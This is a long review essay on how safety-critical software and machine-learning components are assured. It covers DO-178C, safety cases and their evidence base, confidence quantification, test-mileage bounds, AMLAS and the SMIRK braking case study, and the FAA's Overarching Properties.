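DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, is one of the most successful prescriptive standards for software. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. A developer may use an alternative method, but has to explain why it meets the objectives. This is hard because, as Rushby notes, DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for its own methods.

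DO-178C has a very good record. Writing in 2015, Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident caused by software failing to meet its requirements, which is the kind of fault the standard covers. Some incidents had come from faulty requirements, which are outside its scope. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, belong in that second group. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its design allowed. A team can therefore meet every software objective for a function that is dangerous as specified, and it needs a separate system-level assessment to discover the danger.

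Rushby suggests two explanations for the good record. One is that decades of experience have shown which practices work, though that experience is less relevant to new kinds of system. The other is that DO-178C contains a sound argument that nobody wrote down. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, he describes the committee behind such a standard as constructing a generic safety case for a class of systems. The members presumably argue about what evidence to require and why. They publish the list of evidence but not the reasons.

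Michael Holloway of NASA reconstructed the assurance case implicit in DO-178C. Rushby did the same in more detail for one part, the reviews of high-level requirements. These requirements translate the system requirements, which state what the aircraft needs, into what the software must do. In Rushby's reconstruction, the main claim is that this translation is correct. Two smaller claims support it: that the high-level requirements cover the system requirements completely and accurately, and that they add nothing to them.

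Two kinds of objective in that part of DO-178C match these claims, but the purpose of five others is less obvious. One of the five is that the requirements must be verifiable. Suppose a requirement says that the software controlling an aircraft's wheel brakes must release a skidding wheel "promptly". An engineer could test "within 50 milliseconds" more easily. The more precise requirement could still be wrong, since 50 milliseconds might be too slow, but a reviewer comparing the two sets of requirements would be more likely to notice the mistake. Rushby calls a supporting claim of this sort a confidence claim.

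A reconstruction like this is useful when a developer wants to use a new technique. If the purpose of an objective is clear, the developer can argue that the new technique serves it equally well, which a list of objectives alone does not allow. However, the reconstruction does not prove that the original committee had these reasons in mind, and it comes after the standard has succeeded.

Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York compared assurance arguments with a prescriptive standard, DO-178C, in 2013. They examined how a developer would use each to assure the software of one aircraft wheel-braking system. They considered how clear each approach was, how well it explained its rationale, how easily others could review the result, how predictable certification would be, and how much effort it would take. The assurance argument was better at showing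 why the evidence mattered for this particular system, while DO-178C made certification more predictable.

They concluded that the approaches are complementary. A developer can follow DO-178C where its familiar objectives suit the software, and write an argument to explain why those objectives are enough or to justify doing something different. This seems sensible, but they were judging a method they had helped to create, and they used only one example. They did not have rival teams build the brakes or independent reviewers look for planted mistakes, so the comparison shows how the approaches differ but not which one catches more errors.

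### Asking the people who use them

Most of the evidence about assurance cases in practice comes from asking people what they think. HSE published one such study in 2003, a review by the consultancy Vectra of the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British offshore regime. Wilkinson quotes its main findings. There was good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Opinions on whether doing so improved safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefit justified the cost.

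The finding about structured thinking is plausible and important, but it is based on what people perceived, and it doesn't separate the effect of the argument from that of the rest of the exercise. Perhaps any serious review of the platform would have had the same effect.

In 2017, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill completed a review for NASA of what it means for assurance cases to work. According to Habli and colleagues, it relies entirely on published literature and interviews, and very little of that literature is systematic empirical research. The review identifies seven claims that people make for assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues consider these claims a useful start but too broad to test. A researcher would first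 have to specify the kind of case, what it is compared with, the system and who is supposed to benefit.

Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts. The interviewees generally found assurance cases helpful for communicating about safety and for managing safety issues across different specialisms. They complained about poor tools, a poor fit with the rest of the development process, and a shortage of experienced people. Nine interviews can reveal problems that a researcher hadn't thought of, but they are too few to show how common those problems are. People who work with assurance cases may also think better of them than people who tried them and gave up.

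Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed how six British industries use safety cases, to see whether healthcare should do the same. They suggest that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to show a regulator that a service is acceptably safe. A hospital that has to prove it is safe has a reason to play down the risks it finds. After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave gave a similar reason for wanting to call safety cases "Risk Cases".

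Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested experimentally whether the notation used to write an argument affects its structure. The software company BlackBerry QNX says there is "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias, because an analyst who uses it sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. The company also complains that GSN has few ways to express doubt. An author can colour a claim yellow to show that there is evidence against it, but the notation doesn't show how this affects the claims above.

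Finding that people draw different diagrams in different notations would be useful. But to show that a notation made a system less safe, researchers would need to trace the effect to a hazard that the safety case's writers missed or a reviewer who approved something they should have rejected. The report *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* argues that existing notations are good enough but that people need to use them better. It warns that teams who see the task as producing a document tend to write it after the fact, which makes confirmation bias more likely, and then leave it unused.

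### Putting a number on confidence

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate how convincing an argument is, an appealing option when reviewers can't agree. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these techniques, from fifteen papers, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA.

Five of the twelve use Bayesian belief networks. The analyst draws a network in which each node represents something uncertain, such as whether a test was adequate, then supplies probabilities for the bottom nodes and rules for how each higher node depends on those below it. Software then calculates the probability of the safety claim at the top. Six use related methods that keep doubt separate from disbelief. In one version, an analyst divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A claim with good but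 limited evidence might get 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, while a claim that nobody has investigated would get 0, 0 and 1. The last of the twelve uses a weighted average.

The papers usually supported their methods with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the published examples, to make sure they understood each method, and succeeded for ten. They then looked for a case where each method gave an implausible result, and found one for nine of the twelve. Where they could, they made only small changes to the original example and kept its structure, weights and rules, so that nobody could say they had misused the method.

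One of the twelve proposals includes an example about software that engineers have verified with a mathematical proof. Confidence that the computation is correct is a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof, both on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". Suppose the weights are equal, the proof is excellent and scores 5, and the specification is almost certainly wrong and scores 1. The average is 3, in the middle of the scale, yet even a perfect proof that software meets the wrong specification gives hardly any reason to trust the result. The two premises depend on each other, but averaging lets high confidence in one make up for low confidence in the other.

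Multiplying probabilities avoids that mistake but creates another difficulty. If an argument has 71 independent premises, as many as DO-178C has objectives, and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 71, or about 49%. Without the assumption of independence, it could be anywhere from 29% to 99%. The calculation also doesn't give the probability that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if one premise in its safety case is false.

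Graydon and Holloway conclude that regulators should not rely on these methods to approve critical systems until researchers have validated them further. One bad result does not show that a method is worse on average than an expert's unaided judgement. To find out, researchers would have to run controlled experiments or compare past scores with what later happened to the systems. The three methods without a counterexample have not passed such a test either, and Graydon and Holloway could not reproduce an example for two of them in the first place.

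### Confidence that new facts should not overturn

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) still uses probabilities but gives them a smaller role. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, a term from philosophy. A justified belief is indefeasible if no further true information would defeat the justification. For an engineer, this means having looked for and resolved doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision to deploy the system.

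Bloomfield and Rushby assess an argument in four ways. First, they check its logic, to see whether each claim follows from the claims and evidence below it. Second, they calculate probabilities, but only for arguments that pass the first check, which would rule out the averaging mistake above. The probabilities are mainly for less critical systems, where a developer may want to trade some confidence for less work, and for judging the doubts that remain. Third, in what they call dialectical examination, people look for defeaters and record how they resolved each one. Fourth, they assess the residual risks, which are the doubts that the developer has decided to accept.

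Assurance 2.0 also draws on confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy concerned with how strongly evidence supports a claim. An author using this approach asks how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose an inspection passes 95% of sound valves and also 90% of defective ones. A pass is only about 1.06 times as likely for a sound valve as for a defective one, so it is very weak evidence that a valve is sound. If the inspection passed only 5% of defective valves, a pass would be 19 times as likely for a sound one. A checklist item reading "valve passed inspection" would look the same in both cases. Asking about the false claim also helps guard against confirmation bias, because the author has to consider how a bad system might have produced the same good result.

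Indefeasible confidence is a demanding goal, and it is hard to know when a developer has reached it, because a reviewer can check that every recorded doubt has an answer but can't check in the same way that the developer has thought of every doubt worth recording. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that people understand almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them, and that the developers design the system on rational principles to suit its environment. They leave the new problems of machine learning to other work. The goal is reasonable for conventional engineering, although no experiments have yet shown that teams who aim for it build safer systems than teams who follow a good standard.

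### What supporters concede

Some of the frankest criticism of the evidence comes from people who have spent their careers on safety cases. Habli and Hawkins, who co-wrote the wheel-brake comparison, wrote with Rob Alexander in 2021 that the evidence base for the value of safety cases is "poor" and that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". They call published success stories from large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". They reject some objections, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

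They also point out that few other safety activities have better evidence. A lack of proof that safety cases work is therefore not a reason to assume that prescriptive standards work better. Regulators need to know whether a safety case regime is better than the alternatives, and if so where, when and how. A company that puts money and attention into its safety case will probably take them from some other safety activity. Writing an argument that reveals two new hazards may be a poor use of engineers' time if they could have found ten by testing the machine.

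A fair trial of safety cases against prescriptive standards would be difficult to arrange. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share their data, and no manager is likely to pay two teams to assure the same aircraft in different ways. Even if one did, the result might not apply to a railway or a hospital. Habli and colleagues want researchers to begin by watching engineers at work. The researchers would then propose competing explanations of how safety cases affect what people do, including harmful effects, and look for the studies that could best distinguish between them.

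Such a study might settle whether automating the writing of safety cases helps. Researchers often treat writing them by hand as a weakness, but Habli and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from engineers having to understand their own system better as they write. If so, software that produced the argument for them could save a lot of time but remove the main benefit of writing one.

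## Machine learning and the limits of a fixed pass mark, 2016 to 2022

DO-178C and similar standards assume that engineers can write down what their software must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code. Engineers can't trace requirements this way with machine learning, where the developer supplies many examples and an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers fit them. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the ONR, gives the example of a requirement to identify humans in an image. Machine learning is used for such tasks because nobody can write a rule that gives the right answer for every possible arrangement of pixels.

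The training data effectively becomes the detailed specification, and it may differ from what the designer intended. Engineers can't point to the part of a neural network that meets a particular requirement. To correct one mistake, they usually have to retrain the model. Retraining may cause errors on inputs the model used to handle well, so they need to repeat all the tests.

Those tests are also weaker evidence than they would be for a simpler machine. An engineer who understands how a pressure gauge works and finds it accurate at 10 and 20 bar can reasonably expect it to be accurate at 15. According to Adelard, the output of a learned model can be so irregular that results for two inputs do not support a conclusion about an input between them. A camera on a public road will also eventually record something that no test set contains.

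A high average score does not solve this problem, because it mostly reflects the conditions that were common in the test. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warn that relying too heavily on one measure can lead to systems that "meet acceptance criteria but exhibit unintended behaviour". They cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, which had very high reported accuracy but was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male. If the test patients had the same mix, the overall score reflected almost entirely how well the model worked for men. An average also counts every mistake equally, although a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 70 is in more danger than one that misreads it as 30.

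### Three divided by n

Developers can at least calculate how much a clean test record proves. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

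*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 1% of the time. The confidence level means that a system that failed 1% of the time or more would pass all 300 trials in at most about 5% of such tests. It is not the probability that the developer's claim is true.

*Driving to Safety*, written by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND in 2016, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles (3 divided by 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

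Google's test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. By the same formula, that record could rule out only death rates more than about 210 times the human rate.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies during the test. If one person died, the same 95% claim would take about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet as safe as human drivers would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles. It would be expected to kill 96 people over that distance. Injuries and crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test for those. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't show safety by test-driving alone and need other methods too.

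The formula also depends on where the cars drive. When members of the System Safety mailing list discussed the RAND figures, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the figures hold only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers in the comparison. If 1% of the 275 million miles were in snow, those 2.75 million miles would support an upper bound for snow of 109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average. To make the original claim about snow, a developer would need 275 million miles in snow. The trips also need to be independent, because a thousand trips around the same block provide far less evidence than a thousand trips through different towns.

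The calculation was not new. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later discussion on the same list, Peter Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND study had cited neither of two similar aerospace analyses that were almost 25 years older. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in automated vehicle safety, called the study dated because people had since explored the limits of such calculations.

### Sorting scenarios and prompting arguments

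If developers can't drive far enough, they have to search for hazards more deliberately. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), is about functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret a car's surroundings. It covers dangers that arise when every part works as built but the specification or performance isn't good enough, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

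The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. This table gives invented examples for a car that brakes for pedestrians.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera, as the engineers have found |
| Unknown | A juggler crosses; nobody tested this, but the car would stop | Someone carries a large mirror across; nobody tested this, and the car would not stop |

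Engineers start with the known hazardous scenarios. They can improve the system, restrict when it operates or have it hand over control, and then test it again. Next they search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by driving on varied roads, and they can deal with each one they find in the same way. Finally they estimate how likely the car is to meet hazardous scenarios they have not found, and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

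That last estimate is also subject to the 3/*n* limit. If 3,000 hours of varied driving reveal no new hazard, the upper bound is about one new hazard per 1,000 hours, and only for driving of that kind. The sorting is still useful because it makes the developer separate fixing the hazards on the list, which is all an ordinary checklist covers, from finding out how incomplete the list is.

The 2022 edition replaced a shorter specification, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), and is still current. Work on a revision began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The new version of ISO's *Road vehicles* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

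UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in April 2020, goes further towards requiring an argument. Koopman led the drafting of the standard, which applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer must write a safety case, and an independent assessor compares it with long lists of prompts. The standard does not set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The prompts list common mistakes to avoid and topics for the argument to address, such as how the vehicle detects that it has left its operational design domain. Some prompts are compulsory, but the developer can set others aside by explaining why. The third edition, published in March 2023, gave more attention to driverless trucks.

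UL 4600 is therefore a checklist for arguments. It can remind a team of a hazard that others learned about from bad experience, without prescribing the same solution for every vehicle. But the McMaster group's complaint about safety cases also applies to UL 4600. Without a pass mark, two capable assessors may disagree about whether an answer is good enough.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Neither standard explains in detail how to argue that a particular neural network is safe enough for its job. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS in February 2021 to fill this gap. It takes a developer through six stages, each ending with part of the safety argument, written in GSN.

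| Stage | What the developer does | What the stage produces, besides its argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which safety requirements depend on the learned component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for the model, and checks them by expert review or simulation | Performance and robustness requirements; results of the check |
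| 3. Data | Decides what data the model needs, then collects and checks it | Data requirements and their justification; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; a log of where the data came from; results of the check |
| 4. Learning | Trains the model and tests it during development | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that had no influence on its training | Verification results; a log of the tests |
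| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the full system and tests them together | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour |

The second stage must turn an everyday idea into something measurable. In one of the guidance's examples, the safety requirement is that a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the rectangle it draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole person.

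AMLAS still contains pass marks, but the developer has to link each one to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues also say that the system's requirements should state how much risk is acceptable. The method covers only the learned component and assumes that engineers have correctly worked out the whole system's requirements. It was written mainly for supervised learning, in which people label the training examples with the right answers, and for models that stop learning before they go into use. Version 1.1 followed later in 2021. In 2022 the York group published a companion method, SACE, which covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings.

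### SMIRK, an open safety case

At the time, researchers had few complete safety cases for machine learning to study. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released one with its underlying software and data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They believed theirs was the first complete application of AMLAS by anyone other than its inventors.

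When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Hand-written rules then check for absurdities, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes at full force only if all these checks pass.

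The team chose very narrow operating conditions so that it could finish the case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. SMIRK is not meant to recognise people who are sitting or lying on the road.

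Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They judged that a driver would have a good chance of braking for a missed pedestrian but almost no chance of counteracting ghost braking.

Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 images. They used three simulated people and two simple shapes that the developers had kept out of the training data.

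| Requirement | Pass mark | Pedestrian network alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

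For the last row, the written requirement is that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss, but the results table allows 3% to have more. SMIRK with its detector therefore passes the test in the results table but fails the original requirement. An outsider can find this discrepancy because the team published both the requirement and the results table, whereas a checklist entry reading "sequence requirement met" would have hidden it.

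An assurance argument can contain a pass mark just as arbitrary as one on a checklist. The 93% pass mark came from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues adopted it and then checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

### The cost of the detector

SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false detections without its second network, an autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because this one was trained on images of pedestrians, it should rebuild pedestrians well and other objects badly. SMIRK rejects an object when the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images exceeds 0.004.

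The detector rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23, and the remaining 23 were pedestrians whom the first network had found but located imprecisely. But it also rejected real people, so the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 210 to 2,972.

Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most troublesome group and found that SMIRK still met its requirements for them. But in their results, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, or 92%, were images of men. The only man in the verification data was a construction worker, and the training data contained no construction workers. All the additional misses were within 50 metres. Each simulated person appeared in almost the same number of images, so the detector must have rejected the worker in about 8% of his images within that range. That is above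 the 7% limit on missed pedestrians, although the overall rate of 3.2% is well below it.

This is the same problem as in the invented fracture tool, but here it arose inside a careful safety case. The team had planned to check subgroups and reported the figures for men, but it did not apply the pass mark to those figures.

The detector's mistakes matter more because once it rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly from then on and will not brake for it. This fallback is right for a traffic cone, but if the detector rejects a person in unfamiliar clothes, only the driver can avoid the collision. The team also switched the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

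The detector also does not reliably recognise when the car has left its operating conditions. An early version analysed the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out the simple shapes. The team abandoned it, and the final version analyses only the area around the detected object. The final version is better suited to the ghost braking problem, but the encouraging results for fog and darkness came from the early one.

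The team then tested the complete system in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. It chose these from 2,754 combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a running pedestrian and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK braked for all 25 pedestrians and avoided hitting 23. In the worst case, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it passed a second round in which the testers randomly varied the scenarios' numerical values by up to 10%.

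The two rounds include 26 runs with shapes. Even if these were independent trials, the 3/*n* bound on the ghost-braking rate would be about 11%. The huge number of images in the earlier test adds little evidence, because they are successive video frames from 1,888 scripted scenes, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The simulator also limits what the team could learn about ghost braking, since it contains only what somebody has added. A network that can tell a person from a pyramid may still brake for something missing from the simulator, such as a deer.

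SMIRK was useful mainly for showing how much work a safety case for one learned component involves. AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other items, even for an empty road in good weather. The companies involved were also so worried about liability that the team largely removed the records of who had contributed what, which limited traceability.

Later work added some of what the project lacked. ISO 21448 was still a draft when Borg and colleagues used it, and they were waiting for a standard on AI in road vehicles, which ISO published in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800. The companion method from York covers the wider system that AMLAS leaves out. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor the York method provides evidence that SMIRK's results would carry over to a real road, or even to another simulator. In earlier research, Borg and colleagues had run very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different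 results.

### Understanding the model or guarding it

Borg and colleagues argue that they have enough evidence to call SMIRK's learned component safe within its operating conditions. Other researchers doubt that this kind of evidence can ever be enough for a neural network. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the traditional rule that engineers must understand almost completely how a critical component works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They propose trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler, independent systems that check and can overrule it. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which accepts some evidence about the model itself, such as how its developers trained and tested it. AMLAS and SMIRK are closer to this second perspective.

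Bloomfield and Rushby's best argument is that testing alone is not a practical way to show that failures are very rare. A commercial aircraft must not have a catastrophic failure more than about once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would have to fly for around 115,000 years to show this by testing alone. Aircraft makers can rely on much shorter tests because they have good reasons to trust the design before testing begins. If engineers are already 95% sure that a system has no dangerous faults, *n* hours without a failure justify expecting roughly another 10*n*. Without that prior confidence, the chance of even another *n* is only about 50%.

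This makes a gradual launch possible. Ten thousand hours of testing could support 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, while few aircraft are in service, and that year's experience could support the next. But the initial 95% confidence comes from understanding the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that developers of machine learning systems may not be able to claim it. They would then have to rely on a bound of about 3/*n*.

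The argument is much weaker when the acceptable failure rate is higher. If an error in 1% of cases is tolerable because a person checks the result, 300 independent trials without a failure may be enough, whether or not anyone understands the model. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings they only partly understand, based on trials in particular groups of patients. Such statistical evidence is reasonable if the conditions of use match those of the test and somebody notices when they stop matching. SMIRK shows how hard it can be to notice a mismatch.

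A nuclear reactor's guard can monitor the temperature and shut the reactor down, but a guard for a pedestrian detector has to recognise pedestrians, which is the problem that required machine learning in the first place. A guard for SMIRK could avoid this problem by braking for everything the radar detects. It would be simple and easy to understand, but it would cause the ghost braking that the team was trying to prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for perception may also have to use AI, and describe a spectrum between the two perspectives.

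A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) took a firmer line in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, saying that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and aim for the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". Adelard, where Bloomfield helped to develop CAE, takes a similar view in its 2026 report. It doubts that any amount of testing could give engineers as much confidence in many learned components as they expect to have in conventional software, and recommends concentrating on whether the wider system can tolerate the component's mistakes.

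How much a second AI helps depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and an independent guard also misses 1%, together they will miss about one pedestrian in 10,000. If the guard misses half of the pedestrians the detector misses, because both were trained on similar images, the figure is one in 200. A developer can tell which figure is closer only by testing the guard on the detector's failures. SMIRK's guard cannot catch those failures, because it runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian.

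## Aviation's three properties applied to a neural network, 2016 to 2026

Aircraft makers normally get software approved by meeting the objectives of DO-178C, but neural networks fit those objectives badly. One difficulty is structural coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. In ordinary software, engineers can use it to find code they have not tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a neural network helps process every input, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage. A developer could therefore meet the coverage objective and learn almost nothing about how thoroughly the network has been tested.

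The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already looking for a more general approach. In December 2015 it invited specialists from government and industry to a workshop on reducing the existing objectives for software, hardware and whole systems to a small set. By September 2016 they had three, now called the Overarching Properties, and presented them at a public workshop in Texas. Michael Holloway of NASA, who also reconstructed the unwritten argument in DO-178C, wrote the document that defines them. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) recalls that opinions at the workshop ranged from angry to eager.

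The group then spent two years trying to write criteria, much like a checklist, for deciding whether a product has the properties. After European case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in the criteria, the group began to explore a different method, in which the company must argue explicitly that its product has all three properties.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

Suppose a company makes an alarm that warns pilots when the air pressure in the cabin falls too low.

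*Intent* means that the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete. The company has to compare the description with what regulators, safety engineers and everyone else with a legitimate say in the design want. The alarm would lack Intent if its requirements set the trigger at a pressure so low that the pilots had no time to put on their oxygen masks.

*Correctness* means the finished product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions. The alarm would lack Correctness if it worked on a test bench but failed to sound in a cold, vibrating cockpit.

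*Innocuity* means that anything in the product beyond what the description requires has no unacceptable effect on safety. Suppose the company built its alarm with a reused circuit board that can also switch off the cabin fans. The alarm doesn't need that function, so the company must show that it can't cause harm.

A product can have any two of the properties and lack the third. The software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes behaved as its design allowed, so it mainly failed on Intent.

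In aviation, "foreseeable operating conditions" means all known normal and abnormal conditions, both outside the product and inside it. The designer of an automated car can leave snow out of its operational design domain, but an aircraft designer who knows that a sensor sometimes ices over has to count the ice as foreseeable. Holloway warns against both dismissing anything improbable and demanding an answer to everything that anyone can imagine. He thinks history shows that engineers more often err by considering too little. For this reason the definition has no softening phrase such as "reasonably expected to occur".

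Holloway separates the question of whether the three properties are enough for approval from the question of whether a given product has them, and he admits that nobody has proved they are enough. Since 2016, supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the properties cover everything that regulators and safety engineers need from the product, so almost any good reason to refuse approval would also be a reason to say that the product lacks one of them. Showing that a real product has the properties is the hard part, and in 2019 Holloway thought it was too soon to know whether regulators could judge arguments that it does in practice.

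The properties also come with a conventional list of requirements, most of which an inspector could tick off. Six things must exist before a company can make its case, including a safety assessment and a written record of the foreseeable operating conditions. Eight constraints govern how it makes the case. For example, it must plan its process and then follow the plan.

### Five misreadings

*From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) answers five misunderstandings about the properties, including that they are new and that they apply only to aviation. The properties restate what aviation standards already try to achieve. Few of the definitions and conditions mention aircraft, and standards for cars, railways and medical devices contain the same principles.

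Robustness, a system's ability to cope with small disturbances in its input, is relevant to all three properties, although some developers treat the properties as just another name for such qualities. A robustness score alone is not enough to show that a system has any of the three. The developer has to state how much robustness the system needs (Intent), then test for that amount and explain why the tests are adequate (Correctness). The system also has to stay safe when it meets an input outside the range of the tests, which Daw and Holloway place under Innocuity.

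Treating the properties as a checklist is also a misreading. Daw and Holloway call a method a checklist if a company meets goals that somebody else set in advance, and they think such methods work well for mature technology. Under DO-178C, a company negotiates with the regulator over how to meet the objectives, whereas under the Overarching Properties it must also propose and defend the objectives themselves. Even so, in a 2019 document, Holloway suggests that a company trying the properties for the first time could propose an existing standard as its process.

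The last complaint is that the properties are too abstract to use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes a moderate version of this complaint, saying that engineers must refine the properties before using them as a complete way to show compliance. Daw and Holloway reply with 14 case studies, five of them on AI, and conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. The case studies show that engineers can build arguments around the properties, but they are much weaker evidence that those arguments make aircraft safer. In one of the AI studies, on a neural network that monitors a backup battery, Intent and Correctness could not be fully demonstrated because the data did not represent real use well enough. Daw and Holloway count this in the method's favour because it exposed a gap. That is fair, although a reviewer with a checklist item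 about representative data might have found the same gap.

The abstraction also makes assurance arguments less predictable. Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, applied the properties to three machine learning systems for aircraft. The arguments shared some features, but their strategies differed with the technology and its use, so a regulator who had learned to assess one would have to relearn part of the job for the next.

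### Keeping a landed aircraft on the centre line

The researchers who studied the battery monitor, most of them at GE Aerospace, then applied the properties to a system whose failure would be more dangerous. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by the FAA, covers a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the middle of the runway after touchdown. An aircraft might need such a system if its pilots were incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

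"DAL A" in the title is the highest design assurance level. Aviation engineers assign it to functions whose failure could be catastrophic, which normally means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft. The battery monitor was only level D.

The team chose the runway system from four candidates by scoring them on nine criteria. It gave the maximum weight of 9 to whether a working AI model already existed and to whether the team could publish the results. Safety criticality had a weight of 1, and the maturity of the existing test evidence had a weight of 0. These weights were reasonable for a study of how to construct arguments, but they mean the team did not choose the system for the quality of its safety evidence.

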